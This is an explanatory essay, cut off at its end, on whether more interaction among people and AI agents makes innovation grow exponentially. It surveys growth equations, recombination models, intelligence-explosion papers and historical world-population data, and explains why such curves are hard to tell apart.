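# Does more interaction among people and AI systems make innovation grow exponentially, and what would that mean for safety?

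## The claim and how to test it

Innovation is partly social. People copy tools from their neighbours, combine each other's ideas and improve things they did not invent. Many writers conclude that innovation speeds up as more people come into contact, and some now extend this conclusion to AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that work through a task over many steps. The popular version of the claim is that more interaction makes innovation grow exponentially. Whether this is true matters for safety because some innovations create new ways to cause serious harm, and protections against them take time to build.

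Here, an agent is a person or an AI system that can try things out and pass on what it finds. Interaction is contact in which one agent receives something another has found and can use it, so two accounts on the same platform that never read each other's posts do not interact. An innovation is a new method, device or result that works and that others can build on. The popular claim does not distinguish between the number of agents, the amount of useful contact among them, and the growth of innovation over time.

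### Who makes the claim

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain whose neurons are people. New ideas come from luck, small improvements and recombination, the joining of existing ideas, and don't require a lone genius. For example, at least 22 people had invented incandescent lightbulbs before Edison and Swan sold theirs. In their account, the rate of innovation depends on how many others a learner can learn from, how faithfully people copy, and how much variety there is in what they copy and try. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) restates the theory with the same three factors.

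The reasoning about the number of people rests on an earlier model by Henrich. Each learner copies the most skilled person within reach, and most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. A learner with more people to choose from is more likely to find someone highly skilled, so a larger and better connected population can maintain more complex skills. For a given number of people within reach, skill settles at an equilibrium. More contact raises that equilibrium in this model but does not produce exponential growth. Muthukrishna and Henrich also think that too much contact can be harmful, because people who all copy the same success lose their variety. They suspect that human societies, whose networks are much sparser than those in laboratory experiments, would still gain from more contact.

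A bolder version dates from 2007. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, puts the weight on the shared medium through which agents work. Someone leaves a solution there, on a wiki page for example, and strangers use and improve it without ever speaking to its author. Some of the improvements make the medium itself better, which speeds up the next round. For the mathematics he borrows a model of world population by Korotayev and colleagues, in which technology T grows according to

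dT/dt = cNT

where N is the number of people and c a constant. With N fixed, this is exponential growth, and twice the people means twice the percentage rate. The faster, hyperbolic kind appears only because another equation in the model lets technology raise the population that the environment can support, so that N climbs along with T.

The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, but fails after that because families became smaller. Heylighen replies that the feedback has shifted from population size to health, education and other "human potential", which he concedes is hard to quantify. He puts the singularity, the date at which the formula gives an infinite value, around 2040, but calls that date much less reliable than the qualitative change he expects. A more basic problem is that the equation includes the number of people, N, but has no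 term for contact between them, so even a perfect fit could not show that interaction caused the growth.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the idea to AI. They argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new social units of thinking: larger primate groups, then language, then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could run grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They expect the next explosion to come from eight billion humans interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, rather than from a single machine mind that improves itself without limit. They argue by analogy and give no growth rate. Their closest evidence is a finding that some reasoning models do better on hard problems by simulating a debate among several viewpoints,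 but accuracy within one model is weak evidence about the pace of innovation among billions of people and agents.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make a more guarded claim. They write that the collective intelligence of coordinated AI systems "may scale" with the size of the population and the density of interaction, if there is enough compute, and that the gains might be linear or faster than linear. They attribute the advantage of human organisations to parallel work and to the diversity that specialisation brings. They consider it an open research question whether a group of copies of one language model, perhaps with different prompts, can gain from anything like that diversity.

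The answer to that question could determine whether more contact helps at all. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that breakthroughs come from groups whose members reason differently, and that tightly connected groups with a single method settle on an answer too early. They give the example of stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped. Only a few dissenters pursued it until Marshall and Warren produced the decisive evidence in the 1980s. Better communication of the 1954 result would have made things worse. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that the same mechanism applies to AI agents, but their support comes from the history of science and formal models, so this remains a prediction.

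### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is linear when the stock of innovations rises by the same amount in each period, and exponential when it rises by the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the stock, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

Three hypothetical stocks start at 1 and at first grow by 2% a year. The linear one grows by 0.02 every year, the exponential one by 0.02A, and the hyperbolic one by 0.02A^1.5, where A is the stock's current size.

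| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 100 |

By year 90 the hyperbolic stock is growing by 20% a year, and at year 100 its formula gives infinity, which no real stock reaches. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction in finite systems normally bends such a curve into an S long before this singularity. But in year 10 the largest and smallest of the three stocks differ by less than 3%, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide.

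Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, calculated how long it would take to tell linear from exponential growth in productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Assuming a known starting rate of 2% and measurement noise of 1%, they found that the two forecasts would be two standard deviations apart after about 10 years. The same calculation gives about 12 years for telling exponential from hyperbolic growth.

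Those are best cases, because nobody hands the researcher the true starting rate. When Jones and colleagues turned to real American data, which begin in 1890, the test was still inconclusive in 1960. It favoured linear growth only after that. Part of the trouble was that productivity began to rise in larger yearly steps during the 1930s, and a straight line that turns steeper halfway looks a good deal like a curve. (Productivity is also only an indirect measure of innovation.)

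AI research has a similar problem with much shorter series. The research organisation METR estimates the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis that covers models up to GPT-5.2, fitted four differently shaped curves to these estimates and found that they fit about equally well. The plain exponential curve reached a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032, on average, and an accelerating curve reached it at the end of 2029. The author also tried a curve with a singularity, but the estimated date of the singularity stayed close to the one assumed at the outset. A commenter who works on METR's method objected that the series goes back to 2019 and that the more exotic curves would fit the early years badly. The author then added the older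 models, and the curves' scores were still close.

### More agents is not the same as more time

Claims of "exponential" growth are often based on a count of connections. A group of n agents contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 pairs for 10 agents, 190 for 20 and 780 for 40. This growth is quadratic, because doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. An exponential quantity would multiply by a fixed factor with every agent added. If it rose from 45 to 190 between 10 and 20 agents, it would reach about 3,400 at 40.

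The number of possible pairs also overstates how much contact agents have, because each agent has limited time to read, test and absorb what others have found. If each can follow the work of five others, ten agents have 50 working links and twenty have 100, so contact grows only in proportion to the size of the group.

A power law and an exponential are different curves, but even careful authors mix up the terms. Muthukrishna and Henrich write of patents and inventors in cities: "All scale exponentially, with a power law exponent greater than 1." In a power law, output is proportional to the number of agents raised to some power b, the scaling exponent. When b is above 1, output per agent rises as the number of agents grows. If b were 1.2, for example, a city of two million would produce 2.3 times as much as a city of one million, and output would grow by another factor of 2.3 when the population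 reached four million. If growth were exponential, that second increase would come at three million.

Both curves compare groups of different sizes at one moment, so neither shows change over time. For example, a fixed community of 100 agents might produce 10 innovations a year, and another of 400 might produce 80. The second has four times the agents and eight times the output, which gives a generous scaling exponent of 1.5. Yet if each community keeps up its rate, after ten years the first has 100 innovations and the second has 800, and both totals have grown linearly.

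For the stock to grow exponentially, the yearly rate has to keep rising. It might rise because the population does. If the number of agents grows by 1% a year, the rate of innovation grows by about 1.5% a year when b is 1.5, and by about 0.5% when b is 0.5. Growth is exponential in both cases because the population grows exponentially, and b only changes how fast it is. The rate might also rise in a fixed population if each innovation makes the next one easier to find, an effect that economists write as φ in their growth equation.

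Genewein and colleagues make much the same distinction for groups of AI agents. Enlarging a group once, on a fixed budget, brings gains, but coordination overhead eventually reduces them. Growth becomes self-reinforcing only if specialisation frees resources and the group reinvests them in further improvement. They observe that the gains in present-day AI groups often come from parallel work instead, and they leave open whether such reinvestment will ever matter much.

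### What would count as evidence

Comparing large groups with small ones cannot isolate the effect of interaction, because the larger group also has more attempts, hours or computing power. Ten people who never communicate will usually discover more than one person would. A matched comparison solves this by giving communicating and isolated agents the same resources, so that only communication differs.

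Testing the claim requires measuring at least three group sizes, because two points fit almost any curve. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) compares teams of AI agents that share a workspace with agents that work alone, using a benchmark of games called ARC-AGI-3. A team of three solved games at the rate of 13 independent agents, and a team of five at the rate of 33. Counting a team of one as one agent, going from one to three multiplies the figure by 13, while going from three to five multiplies it by about 2.5, so the advantage grows faster than team size but not exponentially. Independent agents often solve the same games, so a team that matches 13 of them solves fewer than 13 times as many games as one agent.

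Testing a claim about growth also requires measurements over a long enough period for the curves in the table to diverge. If the communicating group's output is the same multiple of the isolated group's at every date, contact has raised output without changing the kind of growth. The popular claim holds only if the communicating group's rate of innovation keeps rising by a steady percentage while the isolated group's, with equal resources, rises more slowly or not at all.

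Whether innovation grows exponentially depends on what one counts. Messages, posts and papers can multiply without producing anything new that works, and the number of patents can rise because lawyers file more of them. A better measure counts results that pass an objective check, or that other agents have adopted and built on. Games have such a check built in. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* leaves open whether communication helps as much when feedback is sparse, noisy or a matter of taste, and much invention happens under those conditions.

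## Mathematical models of how ideas produce further ideas

Many economic models of innovation build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. When φ is above 0, a larger stock makes the next idea quicker to find, because researchers have better tools and more to build on. When φ is below 0, each new idea takes longer to find because the easy ones are gone. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much additional researchers contribute when they all work at the same time.

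### Fixed and growing numbers of researchers

If L is constant, φ alone determines the shape of the growth curve. At φ = 0 the stock has no effect on the rate of innovation, so A grows linearly. At φ = 1 the rate is proportional to the stock, so growth is exponential. Above 1 it is hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also covers the range between 0 and 1, where growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. At φ = 0.5 it is quadratic. In that case, a stock that starts at 1 and at first grows by 2% a year would reach 4 after a century, when its growth would have slowed to 1% a year.

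In this middle range, each new idea takes less time than the last, but the same percentage gain takes longer each time. Economists who write that ideas are getting harder to find usually mean that percentage gains are getting harder.

Heylighen's equation is the case where λ and φ are both 1, so doubling the number of people permanently raises the percentage growth rate. If φ is below 1, the same doubling raises that rate only temporarily. For example, if λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, a community twice as large eventually has four times the stock of ideas, but in the long run both communities' stocks grow at the same declining percentage rate.

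Now let the number of researchers grow by n per cent a year, with φ still below 1. The percentage growth rate of ideas, g, is δ L^λ A^(φ−1). As A rises, this expression falls, and as L rises, it climbs. The two effects cancel when λn = (1−φ)g, so in the long run

g = λn/(1−φ)

With n at 1% and λ at 0.75, ideas grow by 1.5% a year if φ is 0.5 and by 0.5% if φ is −0.5. This exponential growth comes from growth in the number of researchers, and if that number levels off, g falls towards zero. The case where φ is below 1 matters most for human history, because φ appears to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

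Like Heylighen's, this equation has no term for contact among researchers. It assumes that everyone can use the whole stock A. Without contact, each researcher would work from a smaller private stock and rediscover much of what others already knew. Better contact can therefore enter the equation only indirectly, through parameters such as δ and λ. If it doubles δ, growth follows the same curve at twice the speed, so a linear curve stays linear. Raising λ can have a larger effect.

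### Duplicated effort

Twice the workers and machines can make at least twice as many cars, because they can do the same thing twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research is different, because a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. Additional researchers therefore help only if they find something different to do.

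*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, in what it calls a conservative estimate, that a hundred times the research effort over one year would speed up discovery only about 30 times. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.74, at which doubling the researchers speeds up discovery by about 67%. Some of this shortfall may come from falling average ability, since the most able people go into research first. The paper cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that this accounts for about half of it. Average ability would not fall in this way if the added researchers were identical copies of an AI system.

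They could, however, duplicate each other's work more often. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four AI coding agents shared a log of attempts while they rewrote a program for reading XML files in assembly language. One agent raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. Another adopted that version, and both then chose the same next improvement. They submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart, down to the name of a helper function, and both scored 8.74. The second agent had read the shared log at the start of its session but didn't check it again before submitting.

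Trammell expects such overlap to be a severe limitation today, because the biases of copies of one model are highly correlated. In his example, quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. He also thinks, however, that developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

### AI researchers that multiply with their own discoveries

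The number of human researchers responds slowly to new ideas. AI researchers are programs, so a more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more of them at once. Ord writes this as L = CA, where C is computing power and A now stands for the efficiency of the AI system. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ+φ)

The stock of ideas now affects its own growth in two ways, by making the next idea easier or harder to find and by supplying more researchers to look for it. With C held fixed, growth is hyperbolic if λ + φ is above 1. For example, if λ is 0.7 and φ is 0.5, neither exponent is large enough alone, but together they make 1.2. If φ is only 0.2, the sum is 0.9 and growth slows down in percentage terms, even though AI does all the research. (Several papers write φ as 1−β and give the condition as λ/β > 1, which is the same thing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and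 Security* (2025) is one of them.)

In this case better contact could change the kind of growth. If φ is 0.5 and AI researchers duplicate so much work that λ is 0.4, the growth rate gradually falls. If better sharing of results raised λ to 0.6, the same researchers on the same chips would produce hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth would require λ + φ to equal exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition. This kind of feedback is therefore a poor argument for exponential growth in particular, since almost any other sum gives slower or faster growth.

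Cunningham and colleagues generalise the condition to include all feedback. They ask by what percentage the rate of discovery rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. The total includes the direct effect, φ, and an indirect effect in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. The strengths of the steps in such a loop multiply. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.8%, the loop adds 0.4 to the total. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total exceeds 1, and it may not stay above 1 because the strengths can change.

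More feedback loops make the threshold for explosive growth easier to reach. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another's productivity, plus an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

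Ord cautions that the equation with L = CA describes more researchers, not better ones, so he calls the result a "labour explosion". Tadepalli (2026) raises a related objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If research depended only on total labour, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

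### Inputs that do not grow

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that how much this limits growth depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, clever design can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the condition for explosive growth is still λ + φ > 1. When σ is below 1, research needs both. For example, if σ is 0.5, labour and computing power count equally, and computing power stays fixed, then ten times the labour raises research effort by about 80%, and unlimited labour only doubles it. Because AI labour cannot raise research effort past that ceiling, growth can be explosive only if φ itself is above 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers would have been enough. Whitfill and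 Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible.

Their data, 27 yearly observations from four AI companies, do not settle the value of σ. They estimate it at 2.58 if raw computing power is what matters, but at about zero if what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Such experiments get more expensive as models grow.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that are all needed, and AI can do only some of them. Making AI researchers more efficient without widening what they can do leaves humans as the bottleneck. With the degree of substitution he uses in his calibration, AI that can do half of the tasks multiplies research output by at most 6, even with unlimited AI labour, and AI that can do 90% multiplies it by at most about 370. Widening what AI can do without making it more efficient spreads a fixed amount of computing power over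 ever more tasks. An explosion requires fast enough progress on both, and it occurred in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck would be an additional constraint.

Time is another input that more researchers can't supply. Trammell writes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. AI training runs and experiments also include steps that must wait for earlier ones. The usual growth equation omits this limit, since with any fixed λ above 0, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the ceiling rises as fast as the research workforce, the usual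 result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it rises more slowly than that, growth remains exponential, perhaps at a higher rate than before.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) states the principle behind most of these cases. Hyperbolic growth requires increasing returns to the inputs that can accumulate, so growth can drop below exponential when a single input stops accumulating. Heylighen's model of world population failed for this reason when better technology no longer led to population growth.

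Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues add that higher output could pay for more chips and data to ease them. But chip factories take years to build, so explosive growth that depends on new factories would be slower than explosive growth that needs only software.

### New ideas from combinations of old ones

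The growth equation takes φ as given, while models of recombination attempt to explain it. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get new ones. When the number of ideas doubles, the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples, as it does with agents. But each successful pair of ideas also produces a new idea that can be paired with others, whereas new pairs of agents become possible only when someone adds agents.

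Somebody still has to test the pairs of ideas. If testing capacity doubles when the stock of ideas does, the share of pairs that anyone tests falls by half. Soon there are far more pairs than anyone can test, and from then on the stock grows only as fast as testing capacity allows. In Weitzman's model, society pays for testing out of economic output, which grows with the stock of ideas, and the long-run result is exponential growth. With a fixed testing capacity and a constant success rate, growth would be linear. More agents help here because they can test more pairs, and contact between them helps because nobody can combine two ideas without knowing both.

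Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, start without a limit on testing. In their basic model, the number of inventions N grows according to

dN/dt = μN^(1+z)

where μ is the rate at which inventions combine. This is the growth equation with φ = 1 + z. At z = 0 growth is exponential, and at z = 1 every possible pair is equally likely to produce something. For any z above 0, N becomes infinite at time 1/(zμN₀^z), where N₀ is the starting number. The date is very sensitive to z. If inventions at first grow by 2% a year, the singularity arrives after 50 years when z is 1, after 100 years when it is 0.5, and after 500 when it is 0.1. (Fitted to American patents since 1980, the formula gives 2027, though Solé and colleagues admit that choosing which years to include is far from simple.)

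An extension of the model lets inventions go out of date. Suppose that each new invention joins k older ones, and that the usefulness of an old invention declines as a power of the number of later ones, with exponent γ. The rate of invention is then proportional to N^((1−γ)k), where N is the number of inventions so far, so a singularity requires k > 1/(1−γ). If each invention joins two older ones, γ must be below 0.5.

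If usefulness declines exponentially instead, there is never a singularity. Only the newest inventions can still combine, and their number stops growing. In one example from Solé and colleagues, it settles at about half a million. A constant pool of usable inventions produces new ones at a constant rate, so the total number of inventions eventually grows linearly, even if its growth looks hyperbolic at first.

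Chance matters most when there are few inventions. In *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (Sood, Mathieu and colleagues, 2010), each new invention pairs with every existing one, and each pair yields p further inventions on average. A new invention among N therefore leads to pN more on average. When N is below 1/p, this is less than one, and the process usually dies out. Earlier models, which used averages, concluded that it always would. Sood and colleagues show that, for any p above 0, the number of inventions can pass 1/p by chance, after which it grows faster than exponentially.

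When p is small, the surviving processes go through a long quiet phase in which most generations add a single invention. The explosion starts after roughly 0.67/p generations, or 67 if p is 0.01. But the chance that a process starting with one invention survives that long is about e^(−0.89/p), or less than 1 in 10^38 if p is 0.01. A process that starts with many more than 1/p inventions is almost certain to explode. A long quiet phase is therefore compatible with a later explosion but does not predict one, since nearly all quiet processes in this model die out.

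The most explosive of these models comes from the "theory of the adjacent possible", Stuart Kauffman's name for the idea that whatever exists now determines what is one step away. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman studied its equation in 2020. In the form that Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) give in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, it reads

M(t+1) = (1−m)M(t) + Σ a_i C(M(t), i)

M is the number of items, and m is the share that disappears in each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and a_i is the chance that a combination of i items produces something new. The sum includes combinations of every size, so ten items have 1,023 possible combinations and twenty have over a million.

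For example, suppose a_i is 0.1^i, so that larger combinations succeed less often, and nothing disappears. Starting from 10 items, the stock grows to 12, 14, 16, 20 and 26 over the first five steps, then to 36, 67 and 666 over the next three. The ninth step takes it to about 4 × 10^27. The model has no limit on how many combinations can be tried, and this step requires trying all of the roughly 10^200 that 666 items allow, which is an extreme form of Weitzman's testing problem.

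The same mechanism can also produce plain exponential growth. Bellina and colleagues treat patents as combinations of technology codes, the labels that patent offices use for the technologies in an invention. The number of codes rose roughly linearly until 1980, while the number of patents rose exponentially. Whether growth appears linear or exponential therefore depends on whether one counts the codes or their combinations.

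### Singularities in a world of finite steps

The numbers in the example above become extremely large but stay finite. If time is continuous instead, so that each new item can immediately enter further combinations, the same formula reaches infinity after 5.1 units of time. At that point the step-by-step version has just 26 items. Bellina and colleagues show that, in these models generally, such a singularity appears only in the continuous version, while real systems are finite and change in discrete steps. They also argue that the date of a singularity can't be used to predict when growth will slow down, because the models leave out the shortages that would slow it.

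Such dates also change depending on when the curve is fitted. Bellina and colleagues repeat an observation from a 1960 paper on world population. If Charlemagne had fitted a hyperbolic curve to the population data up to his own time, he would have expected the singularity in 300 years, while Napoleon, doing the same a thousand years later, would have expected it in 30.

Ord applies the same reasoning to AI research. An AI system takes time to help build its successor, and he calls the length of each such round the generation time. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite period, so the generation time must shrink quickly towards zero. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, computers design faster computers, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely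 many fit into four years. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, even a few seconds, there is no singularity, however much each round adds.

Growth can still outpace every exponential. In one of Ord's examples, each AI researcher benefits slightly from the others' results, so each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. The workforce then grows as an exponential of an exponential, without a singularity. This is one of the few models in this literature whose formula includes gains from contact.

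Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, since designing a better training method takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly go through four phases: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as AI shortens each generation, much faster exponential growth once generations can get no shorter, and leveling off near some limit. Someone who measured only the accelerating phase might wrongly extrapolate to a singularity.

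### Skills that settle at an equilibrium

In Henrich's model of cultural transmission, skill settles at an equilibrium instead of growing without limit. *Chapter 13 Demography*, an online account of the model, explains that fewer learners surpass their teacher at a complex skill than at a simple one. As a skill gets more complex, improvements become rarer, until they just offset copying errors.

In Henrich's original model, everyone can learn from everyone else, so a larger population gives each learner more people to copy. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) separated population size from the number of people each learner can observe by dividing the population into groups and limiting that number. Population size then had little effect on the equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. Larger populations reached equilibrium sooner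 because they innovated more often, but the gain was small unless innovation was very rare. Connecting the groups through migration or trade had a similar effect. How many people each learner could observe, and how accurately they copied, usually mattered more.

Contact can raise the equilibrium when it lets each learner observe more people, whereas linking separate groups mostly helps them reach the same equilibrium faster. Either way, a population still far from its equilibrium could progress rapidly for a long time.

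*Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes a different limit on innovation. People must learn what is already known before they can improve on it, and this takes more effort as knowledge accumulates. In the paper's models, complexity reaches an upper limit beyond which no innovation can occur, though some innovations can make learning easier. This limit might constrain AI agents less because, as Trammell notes, a new copy of an AI system can start with everything its predecessor had learned.

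### Where the predictions could fail

Every prediction of exponential or faster growth in these models depends on an assumption that could turn out to be false.

| Model | Predicted growth | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Growth equation, fixed number of researchers | Exponential | φ is exactly 1 |
| Growth equation, φ below 1 | Exponential | The number of researchers keeps growing by a steady percentage |
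| AI researchers in proportion to A | Hyperbolic | λ + φ is above 1, and no essential input stays fixed |
| Weitzman's recombination | Exponential | Testing capacity grows along with the economy |
| Basic model of Solé and colleagues | Hyperbolic | Old inventions stay useful, and testing has no limit |
| Branching process of Sood and colleagues | Faster than exponential | The process survives its quiet phase, and p does not fall as inventions accumulate |
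| Adjacent possible | Faster than exponential | Combinations of every size get a trial, however many there are |
| Any model with a true singularity | Infinite at a finite date | The time for one round of improvement shrinks to zero fast enough |

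## Observation of human societies: population, cities and research output

For most of history nobody counted inventions, so researchers often use population to judge whether innovation sped up. The reasoning comes from Thomas Malthus. If people have more children whenever food is plentiful, population grows until food is scarce again, and only better technology lets it stay larger. Under that assumption, a lasting rise in population is a sign of innovation.

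### World population since one million BC

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added a second assumption, that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. In his simplest model, as in the one that Heylighen borrowed, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population rises with technology. The population's growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size, which means hyperbolic growth.

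He tested this on estimates of world population for 37 periods. These are some of them:

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Growth rose with population. It also did so in three other sets of estimates, where an extra billion people was associated with 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more growth a year. The fit is poor in some centuries because population stagnated or fell during the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War. But growth began to accelerate long before the industrial revolution. It averaged 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about twice that between AD 1 and 1600.

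This acceleration can occur even if existing ideas don't make new ones easier to find. Kremer's simplest model sets φ, the returns to accumulated ideas, at 1, but he also works out the case where φ is 0 and each invention adds a fixed amount to technology. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population raised to the power of about two-thirds. Growth is still hyperbolic because more people produce more inventions, and better technology supports more people.

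When Kremer estimated the power from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and where he ended the series. Values that high would mean that research output rises at least roughly in proportion to population, so any gains from contact and specialisation make up for duplicated effort. He treats these estimates with caution because other values fit nearly as well.

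The data do not measure contact. Kremer uses world population because techniques such as making fire or iron tools had thousands of years to spread, which in effect assumes that everyone was eventually in contact.

### Dates for a singularity

Several researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population to calculate the date of the singularity. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot put it at Friday, 13 November 2026. The year is easy to reproduce. World population reached 2 billion in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960, and the simplest hyperbola through those two points is 198 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026. This curve passes 5 billion in 1986, a year before the real population did. It passes 6 billion in 1993, six years before the real population did, and 10 billion in 2006, which the world still hasn't reached.

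Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, returned to the question with population figures from AD 0 to 1998, a series for world economic output over the same period, and stock indices going back as far as 1790. They fitted the formula

p(t) ∝ (t_c − t)^z

where p is population, t_c is the date of the singularity and z is negative. For population, the plain formula put t_c at 2078. Adding oscillations that speed up as the date approaches cut the typical error to about a quarter, and gave one solution at 2056 and a slightly worse one at 2079.

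To test how much the date depended on the data used, they fitted the version with oscillations to eight variants of the population series, most of which left out points at one end, and got their main result of 2052 ± 10. But the fit to the variant that stopped in 1970 differed markedly from the other seven. By their figures, the population growth rate also peaked in 1970, at 2.1% a year, so the published date did not come from the years of accelerating growth alone.

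Johansen and Sornette argue that the slowdown in population growth since 1970 is compatible with a singularity. They compare it to a coin on a table, which spins faster and faster until friction abruptly stops it. On this view, humanity has already entered the transition to some new regime. But then both faster and slower growth count as evidence for the argument. Kremer's explanation is that technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, which made people richer, and richer people had fewer children. Population then stopped being a good stand-in for technology, so the population record cannot show whether innovation has accelerated since about 1970.

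Johansen and Sornette also found similar dates in the economic series and took this agreement as support. But the population and output data are not fully independent, because part of the output series was estimated from population growth. The economist Brad De Long, who compiled the series, lacked direct figures for much of the period. According to Hanson (2000), he filled the gap with a relation between population growth and output per person that held from roughly 1850 to 1950.

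The population figures come from few sources. Kremer relied mainly on an atlas by McEvedy and Jones. Angus Maddison's historical statistics draw heavily on the same atlas for all dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Agreement between such series is therefore only weak evidence that the figures are correct.

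Patents record inventions more directly, but the 2027 date that Solé and colleagues got from American patents since 1980 is no firmer. They tried a series of dates, fitted the rest of the formula each time, and kept the date that gave the best fit. Over that period, the yearly number of patents rose roughly as the square of the total so far, which is hyperbolic growth.

Earlier parts of the same record show different patterns of growth. During the industrial revolution, the yearly number was proportional to the total, so growth was exponential. In the long middle period, which includes two world wars and the Great Depression, the yearly number rose only as the square root of the total, so growth was slower than exponential. Even for the most recent period, one figure in the paper gives a power of 1.5 instead of 2. At the same current growth rate, the lower power would put the singularity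 twice as far away.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) omit both the date and these fits from the published version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*. They write that they do not intend their model to reproduce the patent series, and present it as a way to understand when a singularity could arise at all.

### Population as cause and effect

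The correlation that Kremer found could arise even if the number of people had no effect on innovation. If inventions came faster and faster for some unrelated reason, each would allow the world to feed more people, so population growth would speed up too and would be highest when the population was largest. Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, accepts the general idea that more people have more ideas, but points out that a Malthusian population will rise to match technology whatever the source of the innovations.

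Kremer can rule out the simplest alternative, that technology improved at a constant percentage rate, because population would then have grown at the same percentage rate whether it was small or large. An outside cause that accelerates is harder to exclude. Kremer found that the calendar year predicts population growth poorly, but that an exponential function of the year, with a suitably chosen constant, can displace population as a predictor in his regressions. He replies that few obvious economic variables grew exponentially over this period, and that his own explanation follows from economic theory.

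Collins also objects that part of the acceleration may come from people becoming more inventive. Human ancestors reached modern brain size only within the last 100,000 years or so, and some evidence points to a cultural leap about 50,000 years ago. This objection is serious for the first 900,000 years of the series, but much less so for the last 12,000, when annual growth rose more than 400-fold.

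### Regions cut off by the sea

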